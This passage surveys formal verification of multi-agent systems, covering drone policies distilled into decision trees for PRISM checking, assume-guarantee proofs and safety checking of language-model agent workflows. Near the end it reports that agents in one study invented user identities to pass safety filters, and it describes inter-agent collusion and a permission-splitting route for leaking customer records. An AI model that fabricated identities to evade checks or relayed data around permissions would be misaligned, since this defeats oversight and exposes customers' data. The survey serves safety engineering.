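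Kouvaros's *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* reports that the general problem is undecidable and that some designs have no cutoff. Later methods find cutoffs for wider classes, including agents with different roles and agents that interact one to one with their environment. Researchers used these methods to verify gathering and foraging algorithms for robot swarms of any size. They also computed the largest share of faulty robots a swarm can tolerate. Kouvaros lists verifying groups of any size whose agents contain neural networks as future work.

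A manufacturer can easily make the networks identical by installing the same weights in every robot. A finite number of states is harder to ensure, because a network takes real numbers as inputs, and one with memory also carries real numbers from step to step. Rounding the inputs to a grid, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu, gives a finite machine but is practical only when there are few inputs.

### Replacing drone networks with decision trees

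Another way to obtain a finite machine is distillation, or training a simpler model to imitate the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies it to drones that learn to send one another messages.

Three, five or seven drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays in place or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 messages to the drones within 8 cells. The networks developed the meanings of these messages during training.

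The method has four stages:

1. Describe each situation by 50 features that people can interpret, such as the distance to the nearest target or the number of drones in range.
2. Record 100,000 of the networks' decisions and train a decision tree for each drone to reproduce them. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in an action. With five drones, each tree has about 1,800 questions.
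3. Translate the trees into the input language of PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities.
4. Check 18 properties, each of which sets a limit on a probability, such as a chance of collision of at most 1%.

Fidelity is the share of new decisions on which the tree and the network choose the same action.

| Drones | Pairs of drones | Fidelity | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 98.2% | 18 minutes |
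| 5 | 10 | 97.9% | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 21 | 96.8% | 3 hours 46 minutes |

The trees' fidelity depends heavily on the choice of features. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations reached 78.2%. The kind of message affects both fidelity and verification time. Two other training methods, whose messages are lists of real numbers, produced drones that did the task about equally well, but the trees for these drones reached only 86.3% and 84.7% fidelity, and verification took at least three times as long.

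With five drones, the trees met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and compared six of the properties.

| Property | Required | Trees | Networks in simulation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| A drone violates the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
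| Drones always keep a minimum distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
| The team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| The team makes a coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |
| The team captures all targets in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |

The gap is at most 0.6 points for the three safety properties in the table. The published comparison does not include the other two safety properties, which concern deadlock and staying in contact.

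One of the 18 results must be wrong or wrongly described. The trees fail the requirement to capture all targets within 200 steps, with a probability of 43.8%, but reportedly pass the requirement to capture at least three targets with a probability of 70% or more. There are only three targets and every episode ends after 200 steps, so the two requirements describe the same event.

### What connects the trees to the networks

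PRISM's results apply to the trees, not the networks. At 97.9% fidelity, a drone's tree and its network can be expected to disagree about four times in an episode of 200 decisions, the maximum length. A single disagreement while another drone is close could cause a collision.

Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case limit from this. If the tree's probability of a collision is p, the network's is at most

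p + 200 × 0.021,

which is more than 4. A probability can never exceed 1, so the limit excludes nothing, as they acknowledge. The only link between the trees and the networks is therefore the simulation, which is statistical and covers drones that start at random positions. Drones that all start in one corner might collide more often.

The result for the trees is partly statistical. A joint model of all the drones would be too large, so PRISM examines two at a time and adds up the probabilities that each pair collides. If the probability for each pair is right, the sum is at least as high as the true probability of any collision. But a drone's decisions also depend on the drones outside the pair, and the model replaces those drones with random movements whose probabilities come from 1,000 recorded episodes. Farooq and Iqbal put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68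 points for the 21 pairs of seven drones. That error alone is above the 1% requirement, although they write that the total would still be well below it.

The simulation is better evidence of how often these drones collide, because it runs the real networks and needs no trees. The trees are more useful for other purposes, because an engineer can trace which of their questions lead to a risky action and can recheck the trees for different starting positions without retraining.

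### Joining component proofs

Assume-guarantee reasoning offers a way to keep the simple design without losing the connection to the real network. Let M₁ and M₂ be two components, P the property wanted of the whole system, and A an assumption about M₂. The basic rule is:

1. M₁ ensures P in any surroundings that satisfy A.
2. M₂ satisfies A, whatever M₁ does.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together ensure P.

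The first step omits the internals of M₂, and the second omits M₁. If M₂ is a neural network, the second step checks an open-loop property of the kind that neural network verifiers prove.

Suppose M₂ is a network that estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a camera image, and M₁ is the rest of the car. The car travels at 20 metres per second and reads the estimate every 0.1 seconds. It starts braking at the first estimate of 50 metres or less, slowing at 5 metres per second squared until it stops 40 metres later. P is the claim that the car never hits the obstacle, and A is the claim that the estimate is never more than 5 metres too high.

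If A holds, the car brakes no later than its first reading within 45 metres of the obstacle. It moves 2 metres between readings, so it still has more than 43 metres left, which is enough to stop in time. This proves step 1 without using the network's weights. The same calculation works for errors of up to 8 metres, so an engineer whose network fails the 5-metre test could try the weaker assumption.

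Step 2 is the hard part, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures that the camera might take.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analyse an experimental system that steers an aeroplane along a taxiway, using a large neural network to estimate the aeroplane's position from camera images. They leave the network out and compute the weakest sufficient assumption from the rest of the system. This assumption describes every sequence of estimates that keeps the aeroplane safe, so it applies to any network that might be installed. They propose to monitor the network's outputs during operation and to derive training and testing requirements from the assumption, but they do not prove that the real network satisfies it. A monitor can detect a violation only when it occurs, so the aeroplane would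 also need a safe response, such as stopping.

Farooq and Iqbal suggest adding assumptions about the drones' messages as future work. For example, one drone might rely on another to send a warning with a probability of at least 90% whenever the two are within 3 cells of each other. Such assumptions could replace the random movements in their model, but someone would still have to show that the networks send the warnings.

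### Why circular assumptions need care

In the camera example, only one component relies on the other. Interacting agents usually rely on each other, and careless use of the rule can then prove something false.

The two cars at the bridge can both satisfy the statement "if the other car eventually crosses, so do I" without either ever crossing. If both wait forever, each statement is true because its condition is never met.

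A circular argument about two agents is valid if each agent's guarantee depends only on the other's past behavior. Suppose two cars start in their lanes, and each stays in its lane at step k + 1 if the other has stayed in its lane up to step k. Both are in their lanes at step 0, so both are at step 1, and so on for every later step.

Timing matters even here, because if each car satisfies only "if the other car is in its lane now, this car is too", both can leave their lanes at the same moment without violating either condition. The argument about a first failure also doesn't work for guarantees that a car will eventually cross, because a car that keeps waiting doesn't violate its guarantee at any particular step. If the car from the north always goes first, the second car's proof can rely on the first car's without being circular.

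### Groups of language-model agents

Companies now build systems in which language models plan tasks, call software tools and pass work to one another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety in such systems. In nearly all the formal work, the proofs are about something outside the model, such as a plan it has written or the program that controls it.

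A finished plan is a list of actions, and a model checker can test it against rules before any of the actions are carried out. One study checks how a language model has divided tasks among several robots, to make sure the robots do the tasks in the right order and do not collide.

Many systems follow a workflow, a fixed graph that determines which agent or tool may run after which. AgentProof analyses these graphs and took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. It found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows, and 55% failed a policy on human approval. AgentVerify treats the language model as a component that may produce any output, and checks the rules for memory, tools and human approval around it. This is assume-guarantee reasoning with almost no assumption about the model, so the result would still hold if the model were replaced.

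Some rules restrict when an agent may act. For example, it may have to verify a customer's identity before opening the customer's data. Agent-C enforces such rules with a filter that stops the model, as it writes, from producing a tool call that would break them. With GPT-5, the share of runs that obeyed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%. The guarantee comes from the filter and covers only the rules that someone wrote down.

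Writing the rules correctly is hard. In one test, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, and its output was syntactically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may do much better, but a model checker cannot detect a mistranslation.

Dantas and colleagues also find that verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may need hundreds. Methods that analyse a workflow in advance do not apply when an agent plans as it goes, as most deployed agents do.

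Blocking individual unsafe actions does not guarantee a good outcome either. In one study of agents handling customer transactions, filters stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They invented user identities to pass the checks or found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main findings their lowest certainty rating.

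Their list of gaps also includes interaction between agents. Checking agents one at a time cannot reveal collusion, failures that spread from agent to agent, or misplaced trust when one agent delegates work to another. The same difficulty arises in research on robots. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates properties that each robot can satisfy alone, such as avoiding an obstacle, from properties of the whole group, such as staying in contact.

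Permissions can fail in the same way. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send email, and another can send email but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but if the first can send messages to the second, a model checker that lets both agents take any permitted action will find a leak in which the first reads a record and passes it to the second, which emails it out. Blocking all messages between them would make the design provably safe with any language models. But if the second agent has to write to customers about their orders, it needs some information from the records. A filter between the agents must then decide which sentences reveal too much, and no one has a formal specification for that.
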